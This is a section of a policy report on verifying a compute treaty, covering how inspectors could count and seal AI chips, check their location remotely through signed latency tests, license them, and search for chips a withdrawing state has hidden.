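Seals and cameras let inspectors rely on an earlier count instead of constantly repeating it. The IAEA places nuclear material in containers that reveal tampering, or under cameras. If the seals are intact and the recordings show that nobody touched the material, the last count is still valid. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals around the world, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

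Seals could greatly reduce the number of chips inspectors have to check. In a country with 10 million chips, inspectors might put 9 million in sealed racks and sample the remaining million. They would then need about 3,000 checks, instead of 30,000, to detect the loss of 1,000 unsealed chips. But a broken seal shows only that someone opened the rack, not what they took. Technicians open racks to replace failed parts, so inspectors would have to attend repairs or check the rack's contents before resealing it. A site with frequent repairs would gain little from seals on individual racks and might do better with seals on rarely used doors.

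Cameras suit places that chips must pass through, such as server-hall doors, repair rooms and loading bays. They need protection because a state could block their view or replay old footage. Baker describes the usual safeguards, including tamper-evident housings, data authentication and regular equipment tests. If a camera fails for two hours, inspectors should recount the rooms it covered, because three lorries could carry away 1,000 chips in that time. They should do this even if the cause may have been an ordinary power cut.

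The closest precedent for watching a facility's gates comes from the INF Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored a total of three current or former missile assembly plants on each other's territory. Teams of about 30 people lived near a plant and watched its perimeter day and night without going inside. They had their own power supply. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile could leave only through designated gates, where monitors could look at, measure, weigh and sometimes X-ray it. A fence with sensors or cameras covered the rest of the perimeter. The treaty banned open underground passages, and using helicopters or cranes required advance notice except in emergencies.

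The INF experience shows that two hostile governments will accept foreigners at the gates of their most sensitive factories. It is weaker evidence that gate monitoring stops a determined cheat, since neither side is known to have tried to smuggle a missile past the monitors. The inspections ended after 13 years, before Russia developed the missile that the United States later called a violation.

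Chips are also much smaller than missiles. Inspectors at a data centre would have to check every van, rubbish skip and crate of spare parts, and a worker could carry a single chip out in a rucksack. Gate checks would therefore work best against whole servers and racks. For individual chips, inspectors would rely more on sealed racks, cameras in repair rooms and random checks of the register.

Inspectors can learn which exits to watch by checking a facility's design. The IAEA requires states to submit floor plans of nuclear facilities, and its inspectors compare them with the building during and after construction, sometimes using equipment that can detect nearby underground rooms. Data-centre inspectors would look for unlisted storage rooms, freight lifts, tunnels and connections to neighbouring buildings. Iraq's convoy left Falluja by a rear exit, and a state could likewise remove chips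 through a door that inspectors had missed.

Power meters can add a rough check. Removing 1,000 running H100-equivalents would cut a site's power draw by one or two megawatts. That drop would be obvious at a site with 5,000 chips, but at a site with 100,000 it would be about 1 per cent of the load and easy to mistake for a change in customer demand.

### Controlling every departure

Article V requires 14 days' notice and prior approval for transfers, which gives inspectors time to arrange to watch each move. The technical body can also require records showing who held the chips at each stage. For an international transfer, both governments must coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the technical body.

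Inspectors could check a load by matching its serial numbers to the approved list, testing a few chips, sealing the lorry and repeating the count on arrival. Baker also suggests cameras and satellite trackers on the vehicles. The arrival count is essential because an authorised lorry could stop on the way and unload chips.

Broken chips create a larger problem than planned transfers. If one chip in 50 failed each year, a country with a million chips would have 20,000 broken chips a year, 20 times the loss that inspectors want to detect. The draft therefore treats broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. Inspectors must oversee the destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell components without permission.

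The certificate is reliable only if inspectors first identify the chips correctly, because a state could shred dummies and keep the real ones. A timed calculation cannot identify a chip that is supposed to be broken, so inspectors would have to examine the hardware. AI chips have distinctive features, including large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, that should make a crude substitute recognisable. Baker suggests keeping old chips in monitored storage until they are obsolete, instead of destroying them immediately. This would be less attractive once a state had given notice, because it would leave possibly repairable chips in the country.

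The emergency exception is the weakest of the transfer rules because the draft sets no deadline for reporting the move. A better rule would still let operators move chips before inspectors arrive, since waiting during a fire or flood could destroy them, but it would require a report within 24 hours with serial numbers and a destination. An operator able to load the chips onto lorries should also be able to send that list. The rule would also let inspectors recount both sites immediately.

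### From the day of notice to the last day

When a state gives notice, its latest register could be almost 90 days old, which is long enough for a prepared state to have moved 1,000 chips and finished a prohibited training run. The treaty should therefore require a new register within a day or two of the notice, and inspectors should start checking it at once.

Inspectors could begin by examining the seals, reviewing recent camera footage and checking a random sample of chips across all the sites. That would reveal a large loss within days. They should then do a full recount, with transfers suspended so that no chip is counted twice. A million H100s fill 125,000 eight-chip servers. If a two-person team could check the labels on 200 servers a day, 50 teams would finish in about two weeks. That rate is an assumption, but the total is similar to the 7 to 14 days that up to ten IAEA inspectors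 may spend taking the annual inventory of one large nuclear facility.

Inspectors can then balance the account:

missing chips = chips at the last count + approved arrivals − approved departures − certified destructions − chips found now

Suppose the last count found 1,000,000 chips. Since then 20,000 have arrived, 300,000 have left with approval and inspectors have certified the destruction of 12,000. There should be 708,000 left. If inspectors find 707,200, the state has to explain what happened to the other 800. Chips can be counted one by one, so an honest state's account should balance exactly once inspectors have corrected clerical mistakes. Nuclear plants that handle powders and liquids, by contrast, always have some measurement error.

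Inspectors would repeat the sample at least monthly and update the balance as the state removed or disabled its chips. If a seal broke or a camera failed, they would recount only the affected rooms, so a small interruption would not invalidate the whole record. On the last day of the notice period, they would publish a final balance with any unexplained losses. Even if the state then denied them access, other states would know how many chips to look for, just as the IAEA knows how much Iranian uranium is unaccounted for.

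### How custody could fail

| Failure | Sign it would leave | Check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False repair or scrap claims | An unusual failure rate, or more destruction certificates than identified chips | Identify each chip before destruction and watch the process |
| Substitution of dummies or older chips | Hardware that does not match its label, or a fall in power use | Open random cases and time a known calculation |
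| Unreported emergency transfer | A departure on camera with no matching report, or an empty rack | Compare gate records with transfer reports and recount both sites |
| Diversion during an approved transfer | A late arrival, a broken seal or an unexplained stop | Count the load at both ends and check the vehicle's tracker |
| Splitting into small lots | A few missing chips at many sites | Sample every site and keep a national total |
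| Exclusion of inspectors | Cameras and electronic seals stop reporting, or staff refuse entry | Watch the exits from outside and recount everything on return |

Removals in small lots would probably be the hardest of these to notice in time. A state could take ten chips from each of 100 facilities and describe each loss as a local mistake. The national sample would still have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip, but a single one would look like a clerical error. Inspectors would have to respond with a full count at that site and a larger sample elsewhere, which would irritate honest operators.

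False claims that chips were scrapped are easier to control because every chip due to be scrapped has to go through one of a few destruction sites. Replacing chips with substitutes is expensive if inspectors use timed tests, because the state must leave behind hardware that performs almost as well as the chips it took.

No custody system can prevent a government from expelling inspectors. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors within days of cutting the agency's seals. Cameras that send signed images abroad would at least preserve evidence until inspectors were expelled, and the other members would know from the latest balance how many chips were then at risk.

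The record of nuclear inspections is somewhat encouraging. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a declared facility under full IAEA safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had plans to do so. North Korea reprocessed its fuel rods after the inspectors had left. The inspections may have deterred states, or states may have found it easier to use secret facilities. Under a compute treaty, a state with a large stock of unregistered chips would also have an easier option than diverting registered ones.

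### Costs, commercial secrets and military sites

Baker roughly compared the cost of inspecting AI chips with that of inspecting nuclear facilities. In each of 2019 and 2020, the IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections and verified 25,000 seals. He estimated that its inspectors also examine about 140,000 other items a year. He also estimated that interruptions to nuclear plants cost about 0.002 per cent of gross world product, and that chip inspections would cost about 0.006 per cent even if AI chips produced all of the world's output.

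Baker's calculation was for detecting 10,000 chips used for a year. Looking for 1,000 chips every month is much more demanding and would take 36,000 checks a year with a register of a million chips. If examining one chip put 100 out of use for a day, as Baker assumed, the checks would reduce the country's AI computing by about 1 per cent, equivalent to leaving 10,000 chips permanently idle. If each check stopped only one eight-chip server for a day, the loss would be about 0.08 per cent, or 800 idle chips. Reading a label might not interrupt the server, so most of the loss would come from functional tests.

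Gate monitoring would need many more people than sampling would. At the INF Treaty's level of about 30 monitors per site, 100 data centres would need 3,000 monitors. Consolidating the chips into fewer buildings would reduce the number, though a government that fears an attack would resist doing so.

Data-centre operators would worry that foreign inspectors could steal designs, customer data or model weights. Checking that chips have not been moved requires much less access than checking what they are computing. Inspectors have to see labels, doors and outgoing loads, but they do not have to read data. Cameras can face the exits instead of the screens. A timed test can run on a server after its operator has cleared the memory and disconnected the server from the network.

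Arms inspectors have worked under similar restrictions. Under START I, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, the host country escorted inspectors, controlled their travel and supplied some of their equipment, which the inspectors could test for sabotage. Private industry is also used to inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out that two government inspectors are based at every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. But those inspectors work for the US government, so the example does little to ease fears of foreign espionage.

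The register is sensitive because an attacker could use it to find the chips. A state could deposit it in an encrypted form that prevents later changes and reveal only the entries that inspectors select. That would be enough for random checks, but inspectors could not compare the whole list with sales records or look for duplicate numbers. That limit would weaken the first inventory, where an undetected error does the most lasting damage.

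Military and intelligence sites pose the most serious difficulty. Scher and colleagues expect that some agencies will want no monitoring of their data centres, even those large enough to fall under the treaty. Article VII of the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. A government could use an approved transfer to move chips from a commercial data centre to a military one, where inspectors would see less, and then remove them from there.

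The INF arrangement suggests a compromise. Inspectors could stay outside the military site, watch its gates and name a random set of registered chips. The host would bring those chips to a room at the perimeter within a few hours for testing. This would confirm that the registered chips were still under the site's control without showing inspectors what else was inside. It would not reveal unregistered chips or what any chips were computing, and servers would be out of use while staff moved them.

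The treaty could also fix the number of chips at each military site and ban transfers into these sites from the day a state gives notice. Defence ministries would object that they might need more computing in a crisis. But if they could bring in commercial chips during the notice period, their heavily guarded sites would be the easiest places to hide them.

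## Checking chip location remotely and disabling chips that leave

Inspectors can count chips in person once a month at most, and a departing state can end the counts by refusing them entry. Electronic checks could run every day from outside the country, and engineers could design chips that stop working without a current permission. Most work on these methods comes from American efforts to stop chip smuggling, where the suspect is usually a company. A withdrawing state would be a much stronger opponent, with its own laboratories, control over the networks on its territory and a notice period of up to a year in which to try to defeat the controls.

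### How a chip can show roughly where it is

*Location attestation* is a chip's cryptographically signed evidence of roughly where it is. The manufacturer stores a secret number, the private key, inside each chip and gives inspectors a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that the public key confirms. A check then takes four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
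2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm which chip signed.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The random number is different each time, so nobody can reuse a reply recorded last week. The distance comes from a simple formula:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

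If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. Light covers about 300,000 km a second, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km.

| Round trip | Limit at light speed | Limit in optical fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 milliseconds | 75 km | 50 km |
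| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |

The light-speed limit holds whatever equipment the state uses, but the fibre limit holds only for ordinary cables. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment and signing add delay.

Satellite navigation would be a poor substitute. GPS signals can be faked and often fail to get through data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Several landmarks can narrow down a chip's position, and AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide. The cost is small for a large chipmaker. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5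 million to $12.5 million a year to run.

### Why a short move could go unnoticed

A chip in a declared facility 100 km from a landmark might normally reply in 2 milliseconds, which places it within 300 km because the signal can't travel faster than light. If the state moved the chip abroad, to a building 2,000 km from the landmark, a reply would take at least 13 milliseconds at light speed and at least 20 through fibre. The first check after the move would reveal the longer delay.

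If the state instead moves the chip 50 km farther from the landmark, a reply through fibre takes only about half a millisecond longer. A busy router or a new cable route could add as much. If the state moves the chip 50 km in another direction, the delay may not increase at all.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, estimates their median accuracy at about 60 miles (97 km) and calls this precise enough to identify the country almost every time. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, too coarse to tell nearby data centres apart, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

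Location checks that identify only the country a chip is in suit export controls, because a smuggler has to get chips across a border. A withdrawing state would probably keep its chips at home, where it controls the roads, the power supply and the police. The United States or China could move a chip a long way without it leaving the country.

The technical body could locate chips more accurately by placing a landmark inside each declared facility. A reply within 0.1 milliseconds would mean the chip is within 15 km of the landmark. But the delay includes the time the chip spends signing its reply. If signing takes 1 millisecond, the check can place the chip within 150 km at best, however close the landmark is, so engineers would have to design a faster way for the chip to reply. Inspectors would also have to guard the landmark, because Avellar and Grunewald warn that anyone who controls one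 can falsify its measurements.

### When a chip stops replying

Moving a chip means unplugging it, so the first sign of a relocation would normally be a location check that gets no valid reply. But a reply could also be missing because the chip has failed or the operator has lost its network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these checks work only once operators have installed chips and connected them to a network, so they reveal little during shipping or storage. A state that wanted its chips only after leaving the treaty could keep them unplugged until then.

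A treaty therefore needs a deadline for replies and a physical inspection of any chip that misses it. Suppose the landmark contacts every chip once a day, operators have 48 hours to repair a fault, and inspectors must then see the chip within another 24 hours. If a chip left just after replying, it would miss the next contact a day later, and inspectors would know it was gone by the end of the fourth day, well within a one-month detection target.

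The number of broken chips should be manageable. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a country with a million chips would replace about 4,500 a year, or 12 a day. If 1,000 chips in one building stopped responding together, inspectors would notice at once. If a state removed ten a day from different buildings, the number of chips that permanently stopped responding each day would rise from 12 to 22. Inspectors would clearly see the increase in the national total within a week or two, even if no single building looked unusual. Network faults would cause many more short interruptions, so operators need time for repairs.

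Avellar and Grunewald suggest a physical check in which the owner of a randomly chosen chip, identified by serial number, must send it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. A chip delivered on time was probably still in the country, but it may not have been in its declared building, because a government could fetch it from a warehouse within two days. If a state were withdrawing from a compute treaty, inspectors would need to see a chip that has stopped responding at its registered site within hours of asking.

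*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version of a US bill that would require a report whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted. The bill allows "reasonable time" for checks and repairs, to be set later by regulation. A treaty should state the number of hours, since a departing government could spend weeks arguing about what is reasonable.

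A government could also disconnect every chip in the country from the network on the same day and blame a cyberattack. The other members would notice immediately, but inspectors could not visit a million chips before the deadline. A landmark inside each building could keep taking measurements during the outage and store signed results for inspectors to collect. If the government refused to let inspectors in, the other members would have to resolve the matter politically.

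### Licences that expire

Location attestation can reveal that a chip has moved, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. An *operating licence* is a message, digitally signed by its issuer, that names a chip and permits it to run until a given date. A chip designed to require a licence checks the signature and shuts down after that date unless it has received a new licence.

According to Reuters, US Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, planned a bill in 2025 that would tell regulators to write rules preventing chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, anticipated that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in restricted places.

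If the issuer renews a chip's licence only after the chip passes a location check, a chip that does not respond to the check will stop working when its current licence expires. How much computing a state could do before then depends on when it moves the chips. For example, if each licence lasts 30 days and the state moves 1,000 H100s just after their licences are renewed, with each chip doing 10^15 useful FLOP per second, it could do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP before the licences expire.

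| Time to move and install | Moved on day 1 | Moved on day 29 |
|---|---|---|
| No time at all | 29 days of use, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 day of use, 9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 1 week | 22 days of use, 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP | None |
| 4 weeks | 1 day of use, 9 × 10^22 FLOP | None |
| 8 weeks | None | None |

If relocation takes the likely four to eight weeks, even chips moved on day 1 could run for at most a day before their licences ran out, performing far less than the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. But a state that relocated its chips in a week could exceed the limit before the licences ran out. A seven-day licence would keep 1,000 chips under the limit, because they could perform only 6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time.

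A licence limits how long the chips run, so it gives less protection against a very large cluster. If the state seized a site that could repeat Grok 4's training run in about eight days, a 30-day licence could expire too late to stop a run of that size.

The designer also has to decide whether a licence keeps counting down while the chip is off. If it pauses, a state could store a chip for months and still have 29 days left. Requiring a new permission at every start would solve this. It would also stop a relocated chip from running at all, since nobody can move a chip without switching it off. But an honest operator would need a new permission from the issuer after every power cut, and after some of the hardware faults that interrupt large training runs every few hours.

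Licences would suit the notice period because, like seals, they are reversible. When a state gives notice, the issuer could stop renewing, and every licensed chip would be idle within 30 days. If the state changed its mind in the sixth month, the issuer could send new licences. But a state that leaves with locked chips can keep trying to break the locks for years. Licences could therefore allow more time to remove the chips, but removal would still be necessary.

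### Shutdown switches and hosting abroad

A shutdown switch, unlike a licence, lets the chip run until it receives a signed order to stop, so a state can defeat the switch by disconnecting the chip before the order arrives. If Washington and Beijing each held a switch for the other's declared data centres, either could stop an open breach at a connected site, but the switches would do little about chips already in a warehouse.

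Licences could also require more than one government's permission. If every chip needed signatures from the United States, China and the technical body, any of them could close every data centre in the treaty by withholding its signature. If one signature were enough, a departing state could license its own hidden chips. Requiring two of the three would avoid both problems, as long as the technical body was independent. China could not shut down American chips by itself, because the United States and the technical body could still license them. But if the United States moved its chips while leaving the treaty, it would have only its own signature, which would not be enough to license them.

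Another option is to put the chips in a third country and let both rivals use them over the internet. A withdrawing state could not remove them without the host's cooperation, and bringing them home would mean crossing a border, the kind of move location attestation detects best. The host could also cut off the state's access on the day the state gave notice.

Recent US policy shows why governments might distrust relying on chips hosted abroad. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the November rules that restrict Chinese companies' use of rented chips overseas also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A country that relies on chips abroad can lose them because another government changes its policy, even if it has broken no treaty. It would also have to trust the host with its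 data. Hosting therefore seems more realistic for a limited pool of the most powerful chips than for a great power's whole supply.

### What exists in December 2026

Nvidia already offers software that does part of this job, a free service called Fleet Intelligence that monitors its data-centre GPUs, such as the H100. As Nvidia explained in May 2026, the customer installs a program on its servers that collects measurements from each GPU. The GPU signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the device, and an Nvidia service checks whether they match the expected values. These checks run daily or on demand.

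This confirms that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its settings, but Nvidia's explanation does not mention measuring delays. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the service does use communication delays to assess location. According to Wccftech, Nvidia has said its location technology indicates which country a chip is operating in. It would probably not detect a move between two buildings in the same country.

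On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. By Nvidia's count, Fleet Intelligence then covered more than 100,000 GPUs. If all were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they would make up about 1 per cent of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused.

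The software only reads data, so it cannot disable a chip. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. An inspectorate that wanted chips to run only under licence would need a different chip or an additional device.

Engineers have also tested delay-based checks on the H100. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, cites working prototypes as evidence that the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry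 Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Both sides may be right, since they are discussing different standards. A prototype can show that a chip replies correctly when its owner cooperates, but only a security test by a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip can show whether the reply is still reliable when the owner is a hostile government.

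The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final version. Congress still had to pass that bill.

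The act would help a treaty only indirectly. It applies to exports, so it would not cover chips inside the United States or Chinese-made chips. In the March version, the Commerce Department could choose periodic visits instead of electronic checks. An earlier draft did not require kill switches, and it prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

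The bill's deadlines are also long. The March version gives the Commerce Department a year to introduce the basic requirement, which means December 2027 if the bill becomes law this month. By Rehman's reading, stronger mechanisms could take about four years, until the end of 2030.

In 2024 Aarne and colleagues estimated that robust mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, which puts them between 2026 and 2029. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that one design, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, could probably be ready to install in less than two years. Nvidia's monitoring software arrived within both periods, but it is much less ambitious than the mechanisms in either forecast. A treaty signed in 2027 should not rely on chips that can withstand attack by a state, though it could use simple location checks where the hardware supports them.

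### Older chips and determined owners

Nvidia's software can monitor H100s, but it can obtain signed evidence only from Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a software update could in principle add location checks to Nvidia chips already in use, and the H100 prototype supports this. Chinese-made chips would need their own version. Until every manufacturer cooperated, a departing state could move the chips that lack this feature.

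A secure processor fitted beside each older chip could fill the gap. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Inspectors would have to be present when technicians installed the devices. Fitting a million would be a large project, so work would have to start years before any state gave notice of withdrawal.

The state's greatest advantage is that it physically holds the chips. MIRI warns that current chips are not built to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the private key and faking the chip's location. With the key, another device can answer in the chip's place with a signature that looks genuine. Researchers are looking for identifiers that do not depend on a stored key, including the hardware fingerprints in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026).

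Imperfect protection can still be useful if the state must defeat it on each chip separately. If one successful attack unlocks every chip of the same model, the state can prepare it before giving notice, and the feature offers almost no protection afterwards. If each chip takes a team a full day in a laboratory, ten teams would need 100 days to unlock 1,000. If half of the attempts destroyed the chip, the state would also have to move 2,000 chips to get 1,000 that worked. Inspectors should learn which of these cases applies before they treat a signed reply as evidence. Until then, they should never cancel a physical count because a reply passed the check.

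### Who would hold the keys

Anyone who can disable a relocated chip can also disable the chips in a hospital's or an army's computers. A rival could threaten to withhold licences during an unrelated dispute, and a criminal who stole the issuer's key could demand a ransom. An attack that stopped the issuer from renewing licences would also shut down chips, and shorter licences, which give better control over relocation, would make the damage worse. If 30-day licences expired on evenly spread dates, a two-week outage would shut down nearly half of a country's chips. With seven-day licences, it would shut down all of them.

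China has already objected to such features. Beijing warned Nvidia against adding security vulnerabilities to its products, and Chinese officials stopped domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia's hardware after security reviews, according to the financial news site Parameter. China's concern is understandable because, under export controls, an American company would check chips in China on behalf of the American government, and China would get no similar right in return.

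A treaty could make the checks mutual, but it would have to address the possibility that manufacturers are loyal to their own governments. Nvidia issues the certificates in its GPUs and runs the service that verifies them. If the United States were withdrawing, it could order Nvidia to approve false replies, and China would have no independent way to catch them. The United States would have the same problem with Huawei chips. The technical body would therefore need its own landmarks and its own record of each chip's public key, made during an in-person inspection of the chip. It would also need a share of the power to sign licences.

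Neither government is likely to accept foreign control over whether its data centres run, at least at first. Location checks require giving up much less control, since a false alarm leads to an inspector's visit instead of a shutdown. A treaty could begin with landmarks inside declared facilities and a firm deadline for chips that don't respond. Licences could come later, starting with newly made chips, if independent tests showed that their protection could withstand a state's attempts to break it.

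## Searching for chips that have already left

If a monthly count finds 1,000 H100s missing, and no approved transfer or destruction certificate accounts for them, inspectors have to search for about three lorry-loads of servers in a country whose government may have hidden them. They know the number of missing chips, the serial numbers and the building the chips left, which is much more than inspectors usually know when they start searching for an undeclared site.

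### From the last sighting to a list of sites

The search starts from the last moment at which inspectors can prove that the chips were in place. The proof might be an unbroken seal, camera footage, a valid reply to a location check, or the drop in a building's power use when someone unplugged the servers. The time since then limits how far the chips could have travelled:

maximum distance = average speed × time since the last confirmed sighting

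A lorry averaging 60 km/h could be 120 km away after two hours, within a circle of about 45,000 km², roughly the size of Estonia. After 24 hours it could be 1,440 km away, and the circle would cover 6.5 million km², about two-thirds of the area of China. If inspectors have only a monthly count, the chips could be anywhere in the country. Gate cameras and daily electronic checks therefore help with the search as well as with detection, because they establish when the chips left.

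The next step is to list the buildings where the chips could run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects estimates of how many data centres are large enough and describes what their cooling equipment looks like from outside.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Data centres worldwide with at least that much power | Typical cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
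| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

The data-centre counts date from 2023, and the researchers who made them thought the figure for the largest sites was probably too low. The table also leaves out other buildings with large electricity supplies, such as cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone had 137 known mines, which together had a capacity of about 10,000 MW. A data centre full of ordinary servers would be especially hard to rule out as a hiding place, because it already has power, cooling and regular deliveries.

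Inspectors could draw up this list before any state gives notice, and then look for sites that have changed. They could rank the sites by probability and revise the ranking as they search. Suppose they use intelligence to assign five sites probabilities of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 per cent of holding the chips, and an inspection has a 90 per cent chance of finding the chips if they are there. If inspectors find nothing at the first site, its probability falls to about 6 per cent and the second site's rises to 39 per cent. With only 20 challenge inspections a year in each member's territory, they need a good ranking before the first inspection.

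### What each source can detect

For each cluster size, Scher and colleagues rated the methods foreign inspectors could use. A dash means they gave the method no mark at that size.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – | – |
| Electricity data | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – |
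| Supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |

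Remote sensing helps most with clusters of 10,000 chips or more. It is of doubtful use for clusters near 1,000 and adds almost nothing at 100. Below 10,000, inspectors depend increasingly on people and paperwork.

These ratings are the drafters' judgements, not results from field tests. They also apply to the first round-up of chips when a treaty begins, so the rating for supply records is too high for this kind of search. Sales records can reveal chips that an owner never declared, but inspectors already know who bought a chip that has left a declared facility. They would learn more from purchases of equipment for the new site, such as transformers, chillers and network switches.

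### Satellites and aircraft

A running cluster turns almost all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 m². In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is suspicious. The chillers for a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those on a supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

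Joshua Clymer tested whether a program that classifies satellite images could recognise data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip detection limit is based on this one analysis. Four missed sites are too few to locate the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may have better tools.

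Finding a data centre somewhere in a country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI, which maps data centres from public sources, says it will miss some obscure sites and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. A 100 MW site could run 50,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents. False alarms would make the search harder still. A program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce 500 false leads in a region with 500,000 buildings.

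Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate how many chips it holds. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts one data centre in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW, based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and data on which chips were available. An estimate for a hidden site would be rougher, because the government hiding it would not publish honest filings.

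Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but they too can photograph only the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace to them. It cannot easily stop satellites from passing overhead. The MIRI draft borrows a rule from earlier arms treaties that forbids members from interfering with one another's satellites and other remote sensors.

### Electricity data

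AI chips that are training a model use a lot of power steadily, day and night, whereas most offices and shops use much less at night. Analysts can look for this steady use in a utility's records, but cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and some factories show it too. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents uses about 100 kW, roughly the same as each of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

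Large sites are easier to find because they need power lines and substations that satellites can photograph. Scher and colleagues think that burying the lines would take a long time and that the digging would be visible in satellite images. They suggest that inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter in a country to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. If a smelter were still working, a visit would be more reliable than meter readings, because 10,000 hidden H100s would add less than 3 per cent to the power drawn by a 500 MW smelter.

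A withdrawing state also controls or regulates the utilities that hold the records, so it could delay releasing the records or alter them. Inspectors should therefore collect several years of data while the treaty is working normally. If later records contradicted the earlier ones, inspectors would have a lead.

### Chips that nobody has switched on

All these physical methods detect electricity use, either directly or through the heat it produces. A chip in a crate uses no electricity, so they would miss it. The unpacked servers for 1,000 H100s take up 19 m³, less than a single garage, so looking for large buildings would not find them either.

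SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a thermal drone survey of a 50 MW data-centre building at Vineland. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, found that the cooling units were already on the roof but were uniformly cold because nobody had switched the building on. The survey could show that the building was idle, but not whether there were chips inside.

If the state stores its chips, inspectors can still watch the places where it might later use them. New transformers or chillers at an old factory would be visible before the chips arrived. Satellite monitoring can continue after the notice period ends and inspectors lose their right of entry. But if the state prepared its site years earlier, there may be little to see until training begins.

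### Suppliers, staff and informants

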